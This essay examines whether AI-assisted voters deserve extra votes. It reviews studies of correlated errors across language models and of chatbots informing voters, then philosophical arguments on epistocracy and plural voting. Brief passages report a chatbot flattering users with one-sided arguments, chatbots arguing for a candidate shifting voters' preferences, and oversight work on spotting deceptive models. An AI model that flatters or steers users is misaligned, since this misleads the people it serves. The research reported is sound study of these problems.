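### Whether people copy the AI's mistakes

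The evidence on how closely real users follow a shared adviser is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment at a teaching hospital in China. In the experiment, 336 medical trainees classified 30 chest scans as benign or malignant, some with help from an AI system that was right on 25 of the scans. The researchers then compared the accuracy of three-person majorities with what it would have been if the trainees had erred independently. Without AI, the majorities fell 5.1 percentage points short of that benchmark. With AI help during the diagnosis, they fell 2.3 points short, and their accuracy rose from 70.5 to 82.6 percent.

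So trainees who shared an AI were closer to independence than trainees who didn't, probably because all of them had attended the same lecture and those working alone made the same beginners' mistakes. Trainees with the AI did not follow it blindly. They departed from its answer in about two thirds of the cases where it was wrong, and in 23 percent of those where it was right. But trainees who saw the AI's analysis only during training, and then worked alone, fell 6.4 points short, more than those who had never used it. A committee of three also understates the risk of shared errors, because an error that makes a two-point difference among three people could decide the vote in a large electorate.

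Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that chatting with an AI brings people's choices closer together. They asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on each of ten tasks, drawn from a set of 30, and then let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them by offering 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet the gap between people who had leaned opposite ways still narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. This measure doesn't show whether people converged on the truth or on a common mistake, but accuracy on the tasks with correct answers rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the movement was probably towards the truth. A version of the chatbot that flattered people more brought them together less. Flattery may therefore preserve some diversity of opinion, though not in a very useful way.

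*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that experienced forecasters were copying AI models and found none. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but the models' effect was no longer detectable once Spiro controlled for everyone's movement towards the eventual outcome. The test was weak. It had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the post-launch forecasts dated from early 2023, when few people regularly consulted chatbots. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models Spiro tested, so they had little reason to copy the models.

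One way to prevent copying is to collect people's judgments before they see the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which one person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person, also unaided, breaks any tie. This procedure outperformed giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI correctly contradicted the people it advised, they changed their minds 34 percent of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of such disagreements.

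In the same data, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker agreed with the AI 53 percent of the time, without having seen its answer. People and AI systems find some of the same cases misleading, so having them judge separately does not make their errors independent.

### Different models, similar errors

Measurements of AI models' errors suggest that different models make many of the same mistakes. The mistakes of voters who use different models may therefore cancel out less than they would if each model's users formed a small, independent bloc.

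*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8 percent, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

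Established methods, including weighting the models by accuracy, closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. However, "correct" here meant the majority view of 100 human annotators, so on sentences that divide people, nine models that give the same "wrong" answer may share a defensible reading. Still, Kohli also found about two effective votes in a different kind of task, choosing the better of two AI replies.

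The correlation was even higher for forecasts. Spiro put 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation would appear among any well-informed forecasters, though, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

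These are older models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers were correct. They assumed that an underlying score produces each yes-or-no vote and estimated the correlation between these scores, called the latent correlation. It was about 0.6 between models from different families. For judges who are right 80 percent of the time, that corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.37, close to Kohli's figure. For repeated answers from one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so voters who ask the same model separately get nearly the same mistakes, even if the wording differs.

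Li and Hai also derive the error that remains in an infinitely large majority. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, *p* as each judge's accuracy and ρ as the latent correlation, it is

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

If *p* is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, combining an unlimited number of such models would reduce the error rate only from a single model's 20 percent to about 14 percent.

Progress in AI does not seem to make models more independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI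 Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that question difficulty does not explain it. Stronger models do make fewer mistakes, so shared errors can do harm on fewer questions.

Some pairs of models may be much more independent than the average suggests. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' responses drifted on 62 tasks. The correlation in drift was about 0.9 among most of the models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Drift is not the same as error, so this doesn't contradict the other studies.

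### Asking several AIs

A voter can still ask several models herself. If they were independent, asking more of them would make their majority more reliable, but would also make her more likely to see them disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically, counting a disagreement as visible when at least two models are on each side. With 20 models that are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet she would see such a split about 61 percent of the time.

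The probabilities of a correct majority and of a visible split both approach 1 as the panel grows. If each adviser's accuracy is 0.8 or above, a correct majority is always more likely. Below 0.8, a split eventually becomes more likely, starting at 14 advisers for an accuracy of 0.7 and at six for 0.6. A user who takes every split as a sign that nobody knows the answer would discard a lot of good advice. But a close vote is a reason to be somewhat less confident. With 14 advisers at 0.7, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

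Real models are not independent, and for them unanimity is the greater danger. When three independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time all agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time. Three copies of one such adviser always agree and are still right only 70 percent of the time, but the user sees three advisers agreeing in both cases. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right in over 99.9 percent of such cases. Sasahara and his co-authors suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers would. If the panel splits less often than expected, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, that is evidence of shared errors.

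People give unanimity a lot of weight. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time, with explanations written by a language model. In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Five advisers brought no further benefit. In the income task, people whose first answer was correct kept it 21 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60 percent of the time when one adviser disagreed with a wrong majority.

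Models can also discuss a question with each other before they advise anyone, and whether this helps depends heavily on how diverse the models are. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three to estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar. The models answered alone, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a figure. The agreed figures had a mean squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the plain average of each group's opening estimates. Deliberation also brought the models closer to human reviewers' verdicts on 100 machine-learning papers. Groups of three copies of one model did not benefit from deliberating.

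Discussion removes some of the diversity of opinion that makes it useful. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the variance of AI agents' opinions fell by 44 percent over ten rounds when each agent worked alone, and by 86 percent in fully connected groups. A voter who wants several opinions should therefore collect each model's answer separately before letting the models confer.

Mixing models has a drawback when one of them is clearly the best. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that mixed groups improved more on average than groups of identical models, but were worse at preserving the answer of their best initial member. Mixed groups started with more distinct answers, which helped most when no member had begun with the right one. On another of Kohli's sets of sentence pairs, the best single model was right 84.2 percent of the time and the panel of nine only 77.7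 percent, so a voter who already knew which model was best would have done better to ask it alone.

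## How far AI help improves a person's judgment

The hundred followers in the earlier example were right 90 percent of the time because they copied an adviser that was right that often. Real users, by contrast, reject some good answers, accept some bad ones, and may have forgotten the explanation a week later. To give such a person the correct weight, an official would need to know how accurate she is when she uses the AI, and the AI's own test scores are a poor guide to that.

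### Four quantities

The AI's own accuracy is how often it answers correctly when it works alone. Assisted accuracy is how often a person answers correctly while she can consult the AI, so it is the competence that matters for an AI-assisted judgment. Retained understanding is what she still knows after she loses access to the AI. Error detection is how well she can tell when the AI is wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) likewise separates accuracy from a related ability, metacognitive sensitivity, which means being more confident in one's correct answers than in one's wrong ones.

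Simple arithmetic connects the AI's accuracy to the user's. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of questions she gets right when the AI is right, and *c* the share she gets right when the AI is wrong. Then

assisted accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c.

She does better than the AI alone only if the errors she corrects outnumber the good answers she spoils, which happens when

c / (1 − r) > a / (1 − a).

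If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, it gives nine good answers for every bad one, so a user who spoils 5 percent of the good answers has to correct more than 45 percent of the bad ones to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, spoiling 1 percent of its good answers cancels the benefit of correcting nearly all of its errors.

In He, Li and colleagues' chest-scan experiment, the AI was right on 83 percent of the scans, and the medical trainees who used it did worse. The formula puts an assisted trainee's accuracy at about 75 percent, based on how often the trainees kept the AI's correct answers and departed from its wrong ones. An independent judge's log-odds weight is 1.6 at 83 percent accuracy and 1.1 at 75 percent, so weighting the trainees by the AI's accuracy would give them nearly 50 percent more weight than they deserve. The AI's accuracy can also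 understate the weight a person deserves. A specialist who kept 98 percent of the correct answers from an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, and corrected half of its wrong ones, would be right 93 percent of the time.

### How accurate AI is on its own

Forecasting contests are a good test of the AI's own accuracy, because events eventually settle the answers and nobody can look them up beforehand. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The forecaster de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August he had changed his mind. AI agents then held five of the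 top ten places in the Cup. (He works with a company that makes such agents.)

Metaculus also compares professional forecasters directly with bots. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest they still took the top four places in the individual ranking and beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, so the choice of bot matters a great deal. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI has likely matched people with exceptional forecasting records.

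These results may not apply to a voter using a chatbot. Most of the leading bots are specialised systems, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. He also lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first, as a remaining challenge. A resident of Boulder City needs this kind of forecast to judge what will happen to her electricity bill if the city allows data centres. The contests also score only the bots' predictions, not how a person's judgment changes when she reads a prediction, argues with it and then makes up her own mind.

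### What voters learn from chatbots

The most detailed trial with voters took place in California before the November 2024 referendums. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half received the official voter guide as a web page. The other half received BallotBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the same guide. Everyone then took a five-question quiz with the guide or chatbot still open, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

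On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, people who read it were wrong 24.3 percent of the time, compared with 10.6 percent for chatbot users. The chatbot made no difference on questions answered in the guide's first page or two. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. But that may be only because they gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, not because they were better at recognising their errors.

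The quiz measured people's accuracy with help, and the gain didn't last. About a week later, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without either source, and both groups scored about 66 percent. A language model also graded participants' written reasons for their voting intentions and rated the chatbot group's no higher. The way people used BallotBot may explain this, since in about 35 percent of exchanges the participant had pasted in the quiz question. Those who went back to BallotBot during the week scored about nine points higher on the second quiz than those who didn't, but Ash and colleagues note that these people chose to go back, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

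How much the forgetting matters depends on where people vote. Someone who fills in a postal ballot at home can use the chatbot as she votes, and if she does, her accuracy with its help is what matters. In a polling booth or at a public hearing, she may have to rely on memory.

The California trial compared the chatbot with a long official document. Chatbots had no such advantage over a search engine in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues. The researchers surveyed 2,499 British adults and found that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, who rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched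 two of those topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the work. Its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, notes that the research covered one country, one election, a handful of models and short sessions.

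The British result is a problem for any rule that gives people's judgments more weight just because they used AI. If people learn as much from an hour of searching as from an hour of using a chatbot, the rule would reward chatbot users for doing research but leave out people who did theirs another way.

Chatbots can also teach people where the parties stand. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by the political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues, with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who identified with no party. Their chatbot asked about each person's priorities and answered from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues a person cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. Party preferences and voting intentions barely changed. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge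 about Party Positions* (2025), the preprint on these experiments, also reports weaker effects on votes than on knowledge.

BallotBot had no clear effect on votes either, but the estimates were very imprecise. Those for rent control and criminal penalties are compatible with a shift of 20 percentage points towards Yes. Informing people is also a different task from persuading them. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that chatbots arguing for one candidate did shift voters' preferences.

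Older voting-advice tools, questionnaires that match a user's views with the parties' positions, may have longer-lasting effects. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* tested them during the 2024 British election. Users gained a lasting sense of how close they were to each party on policy, and their party preferences shifted in line with the advice. Perhaps people remember which party they are closest to more easily than the fiscal details of a rent-control measure.

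### Advice on which party to choose

Atkinson and Saproza looked at what would happen if people followed an AI's voting advice. In a simulation, Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. The survey had asked for their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini then recommended a party to each one. The score for a recommendation was

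closeness = −(sum over the three issues of importance × distance between voter and party),

with the parties' positions taken from a survey of political experts. A voter who agreed completely with a party would score zero.

For just over half of the voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their views than the party they had voted for. For about a third it was the same party, and for about 12 percent it was further from their views. The gains were larger among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. But Gemini picked the closest party for only 68 percent of the voters, while the formula above always finds it. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, compared with 19 percent under the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent under the formula.

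Nobody in the study received this advice, so the study shows how accurate the AI was but not how accurate people would be with its help. The measure also covers only three issues, so a voter who rejected the recommended party because she distrusted its leader would count as having chosen badly.

Users' sense of having learned something is weaker evidence than any of these tests. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a German voting-advice chatbot mostly agreed that they now understood the political landscape better, and those who used chatbots every day were more likely than others to report a large gain. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) measured knowledge and confidence before and after 397 political conversations with a chatbot. Users became more confident when more of the chatbot's text consisted of explanation, and their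 own reflection accounted for only part of this. Their knowledge improved only to the extent that they engaged, for instance by reasoning or expressing doubt in their messages. These are associations, but they suggest that a good explanation can make a passive reader more confident without making her more accurate.

### When people make a better AI worse

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was the better of the two, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of the experiments used simple classification systems and all of them predate today's leading models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

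Newer experiments with language models had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini and more than 420 people questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority of the people who answered each question were right 49.9 percent of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers according to their confidence was right 69.3 percent of the time. The rule could add little because the people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions.

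Xu and colleagues took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, and the gain on those it got wrong was not statistically significant. In another form of help, the AI split a question into parts and left the uncertain ones to the person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long documents but did not help with spotting deception.

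In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured error detection more directly. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions similar to those faced by annotators who check AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three answered each question, and each committee's most common answer counted. Some raters worked unaided, some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, and some worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in. The table splits the committees' accuracy by whether the model, answering alone, was right.

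| Committee | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

Sonnet's help hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy. It lowered their accuracy by 16 points on the questions the model got wrong and raised it by 7 points on the others. At these rates, help starts to raise overall accuracy once the model is right about 69 percent of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. If a model that was right 90 percent of the time had the same effects, it would raise the committees' accuracy from about 72 to 77 percent, a useful gain that would still leave them 13 points behind the model. Their log-odds weight would be 1.2, compared with 2.2 for the model.

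Seeing alternative answers did not help raters much. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16 percent on a set about values. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first. The effect of help also varied widely by topic. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on a fact-checking set, possibly because the assistant could not search the web.

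Shi and colleagues caution that the help may not have caused all the differences between conditions. They also picked questions that both people and models often get wrong, so a voter asking a model what a pamphlet says would probably do better than these figures suggest. For a yes-or-no vote, though, the column for the model's errors matters most, since a majority can overrule a shared adviser's mistake only if most voters get that question right.

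The unaided committee answered some questions correctly that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0 percent. But when Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and pairings, the best selection rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

### Hearing both sides

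The form of the advice can matter as much as the model that gives it. One form is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people, using claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

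Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Among people who instead questioned a single AI assigned to argue for one answer, true or false, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although both groups had help from the same model. The groups were small, and 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Combining the judges' votes after the debate helped further. Simple majorities were right 62.5 percent of the time, and majorities weighted by each judge's stated confidence were right 65.3 percent of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Confidence was a useful guide to correctness here. Three quarters of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but only 28 percent of all judgments were that confident.

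The paper's title is more negative about AI judges than its results are. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent when the researchers had given it no prior belief, while the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

### Knowing more and voting correctly

None of these trials scored anyone's vote on an AI measure as right or wrong. The BallotBot quiz could test whether people knew what share of Californians already lived under local rent control, because the guide contained the answer, but it couldn't score their views on whether the state should allow more of it. Atkinson and Saproza's closeness score is the nearest thing to a measure of correct voting, and it depends on experts being able to say where each party stands.

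A vote on data centres has no such answer key. To mark the votes on Question 1, a researcher would have to know how data centres in the Eldorado Valley would have affected rents, water use and electricity bills, and how much each voter cared about those things and about the desert. Boulder City voted No, so nobody will observe those effects. Even if they were known, two residents might agree on every figure and still vote differently without either being mistaken.

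## Arguments for and against giving better judges more votes

If two residents can agree on every figure and still vote differently, it isn't obvious that one vote on a data centre can be better than another. Someone who wants AI-assisted people to have extra votes has to show that it can, and then has more to prove. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some outcomes of a collective decision are better than others.
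2. AI-assisted people are more likely to choose the better outcomes.
3. Officials can identify these people.
4. Whoever is more likely to choose well should have more power.

The American philosopher David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", examined an older version of this argument in *Making truth safe for democracy*. That version holds that political claims can be true or false, that a few people know the truth about them much better than the rest, and that this knowledge is a strong moral reason for those few to hold power. Someone who denies any one of these claims can reject the conclusion. Estlund reads Socrates as denying that a few people know much better than the rest.

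The trials with chatbots support the premise that people choose better with AI assistance, though mainly on questions of fact and mainly while they have access to the AI. Whether officials could identify these people is a separate, practical question. The premises about outcomes and about power are philosophical, and most of the dispute is about power.

### Better and worse outcomes

Some democrats think an election is just, whatever its result, if every adult has an equal vote and nobody interferes with the voting or the count. Thomas Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, calls them procedural democrats. They believe either that no result is the correct one or that correctness has nothing to do with justice.

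Mulligan, a philosopher who defends unequal votes, contrasts this picture with the case of a sick man, Jones, whose doctors all want him to live but disagree about which of two treatments will save him. Politics resembles Jones's case to the extent that people share an aim and disagree about how to reach it. Mulligan thinks a very general aim, such as justice, would be enough, and that people may share such an aim on only some political questions.

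Many defenders of equal votes already assume that there is a truth for voters to find, because they recommend majority rule on the grounds that Condorcet's theorem shows large majorities find it. They can't consistently reject that assumption when someone else uses it to argue for unequal votes.

The premise is partly true of Boulder City's Question 1. If data centres had raised everyone's bills and brought in hardly any rent, nearly all residents would have called that a bad outcome. But an extra vote also counts on the part of a question that has no correct answer. Suppose that 1,000 residents agree on all the facts, but 520 of them care more about the desert and 480 care more about the rent. In the first group 20 percent use AI, and in the second 40 percent do. If every AI user gets two votes, the desert side has 624 votes and the rent side has 672. The extra votes reverse the result even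 though nobody was mistaken.

### Mill's plural votes

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for unequal votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that nearly every adult should have a vote and that better-educated people should have two or more. When two people with a joint interest disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it more unjust for the better judgment to give way to the worse than the reverse. In national affairs, he argued, neither has to give way completely, because a country can count every opinion and give some more weight.

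In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund finds two motives in Mill's proposal for plural voting. One is to prevent what Mill called class legislation. Manual labourers were about to become the majority of voters, and Mill feared that they could then pass laws in their own favour without persuading anyone else. The other is to build into political institutions the principle that some opinions are worth more than others. Mill believed that a constitution shapes a nation's character, and that one giving ignorance as much power as knowledge would teach people something false. He therefore wanted plural voting for its own sake, even if equal votes worked well.

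Mill set conditions on extra votes that matter for any modern version. He ruled out basing them on property, except as a temporary measure, because wealth depends much more on accident than on merit. He also required that people with fewer votes be able to understand the reasons for the difference and see that those reasons are just. As evidence of ability, he suggested university degrees, professional qualifications and several years in a skilled occupation, and he insisted that even the poorest person be able to earn extra votes through voluntary examinations.

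Mill's last condition was that people with extra votes must never be able to outweigh everyone else put together. This limit protects other voters less than it seems to. In the earlier example, the hundred followers of one AI adviser held well under half of the votes, even after officials had given them too much weight, yet its advice decided every question. Mill worried about a class that might act together, but people who have never met can also act together if they get their advice from the same source.

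Mill's position also raises the question of why an incompetent person should have even one vote, if votes should follow competence. Turner, in *What justifies electoral voice?*, compares this person to someone who knows nothing about football and emails the manager of Manchester United about Saturday's team. The sender would expect the manager to ignore him and wouldn't feel insulted. Turner answers that votes serve two purposes for Mill. They communicate people's interests and points of view, which requires no special ability, so everyone needs a vote. They also help choose the best means to the common good, which does require ability, so some people should have more than one.

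On this reading, a tenant gets a vote on Question 1 because the outcome affects her electricity bill, and a resident who understands cooling systems gets a second vote for that knowledge. This is the most attractive version of the proposal, since everyone's interests still count. But the second vote also counts the expert's own interests and tastes twice, as in the example of the desert and the rent. To count interests and knowledge separately, a town would need two ballots.

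### Competent government, and other forms of epistocracy

Jason Brennan, the best-known living defender of epistocracy, argues that people who have to live with the result of a vote have a claim to competent government. Landa and Pevnick explain the reasoning with a comparison in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*. People accept strict tests for airline pilots, who have power over other people's lives, but don't demand similar tests for water-skiers, who mostly endanger themselves. Voters are more like pilots, because the laws they choose bind everyone.

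The comparison with pilots supports a claim to competent decisions more clearly than a claim to competent voters. A bad pilot can crash a plane on her own, whereas a bad voter casts one ballot among thousands. If voters err independently and are, on average, slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large electorate can be very reliable even though most of its members are not. Brennan does not think real voters are that reliable, and Mulligan quotes him as saying there is strong evidence that they are, on average, right less than half the time. If so, people subject to the electorate's decisions have a real complaint, though they could respond by demanding either better advice for voters or different vote weights.

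Extra votes are the mildest form of epistocracy. A stricter form restricts the vote to those who pass a test, which gives everyone else a weight of zero. This excludes too many people even if accuracy is the only goal, because the log-odds formula gives zero only to someone who does no better than chance. Excluding a resident who is right 60 percent of the time discards useful information. Mulligan, who wants as wide a suffrage as possible, also warns that exams would discourage people from taking part.

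A third form gives the knowledgeable a veto. *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate between Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan, uses the example of a panel of economists with the power of review. Such a panel could have overruled a Yes vote on Question 1 but could not have turned the No into a Yes, so it would have protected residents from a bad data centre but not from losing a good one. A veto suits decisions in which one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

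### Mulligan's updated plural voting

Mulligan argues that modern mathematics now supports Mill's view, since the most accurate rule for independent voters gives each of them a weight that rises with competence. He would scale the weights so that the least competent voter has one vote. He does not recommend adopting the system now. He sets aside whether it would be just, and writes that he has "no idea" whether it would produce better results in practice.

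His main innovation is a way to set the weights without an exam. An electoral authority would record how everyone votes and run a procedure called Q, which the economist Eyal Baharad and colleagues developed. Q begins by giving every voter the same provisional competence. It uses these figures and the votes to estimate how likely each side was to be correct in every past election. It then uses those estimates to find the competences that would best explain the votes, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. A voter who often sides with people who seem reliable ends up with a high estimated competence.

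Mulligan illustrates Q with eleven elections and seven simulated voters, whose competences range from 0.25 to 0.9. Simple majorities pick the correct side in six elections. Q is given the votes but not the correct answers, and it estimates the voters' competences well enough to pick the correct side in all eleven.

But Q assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, and voters who share an AI adviser tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier electorate, a hundred voters follow an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time. Given a long voting record, Q at first identifies the correct side in almost every past election, and so estimates the followers' competence at about 0.9. That estimate gives the hundred enough weight to outvote everyone else, so in the next round Q treats the adviser's side as correct in every election, including those where it was wrong. Q then rates the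 followers as infallible, and nothing in later rounds corrects this. The whole electorate is then right only as often as the adviser. Q would have to detect common sources of advice before anyone could use it on voters with chatbots.

Mulligan would keep the weights secret, perhaps even classified, so that nobody could boast of having a stronger vote. He counts secrecy as an advantage because it spares people an insulting comparison. But secrecy also conflicts with Mill's condition, because a resident can't see that a weight is just when she doesn't know what it is and would need the voting records of millions of strangers to check it.

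### Whether a larger group beats its wisest members

Aristotle agreed that some people are wiser than others but doubted that this settled who should rule. Estlund illustrates the point with an exam. The best candidate in a room would do better if she could work with the next few best, even though they are less able, because each of them knows some things that she doesn't. So the wise few may be better than everyone else but worse than a larger group that includes them. Aristotle made an exception for someone so superior that the others had nothing to add. He thought it would be ridiculous for the others to claim to rule over that person.

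The epistocrat can accept all of this. People can contribute what they know to a discussion without voting, so a town could hold a long public debate and then let only its wisest members decide. Even if everyone votes, that doesn't mean their votes should be equal. In Mulligan's medical example, Jones has a specialist who is right 75 percent of the time and four interns who are each right 60 percent of the time. The interns' opinions help him, as Aristotle would expect, but only when the specialist's opinion counts for more. If Jones counts all five opinions equally, his chance of the right treatment is 73.4 percent, which is worse than following the specialist alone. If he follows the specialist unless all four interns disagree with the specialist, his chance rises to 76.3 percent.

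Aristotle's larger group is wiser because its members know different things. AI advice weakens this point because residents who have all questioned the same chatbot may have little to tell each other. But it also strengthens the point, because a resident who has never used a chatbot and remembers how the council dealt with its last developer becomes more valuable in such a group. Even if she is less accurate than her neighbours on most questions, her vote may be among the few that don't repeat the same mistake.

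### From expertise to authority

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know which, but argues that it doesn't follow that these people should rule. Estlund calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff uses the term "the epistocratic claim" for the missing step, that superior knowledge gives experts a warrant for political authority.

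People often have expertise without authority. A doctor who knows that a patient should stop smoking may tell him so, but may not lock up his cigarettes. Smoking, however, is mostly the patient's own business, and Mill excluded private matters from his scheme. In a public vote, some people's judgment will bind others no matter how the votes are weighted. Caplan makes this reply in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He writes that "there are more of us" is a much less satisfactory reason for obeying a majority than "I know best", when the latter is accurate.

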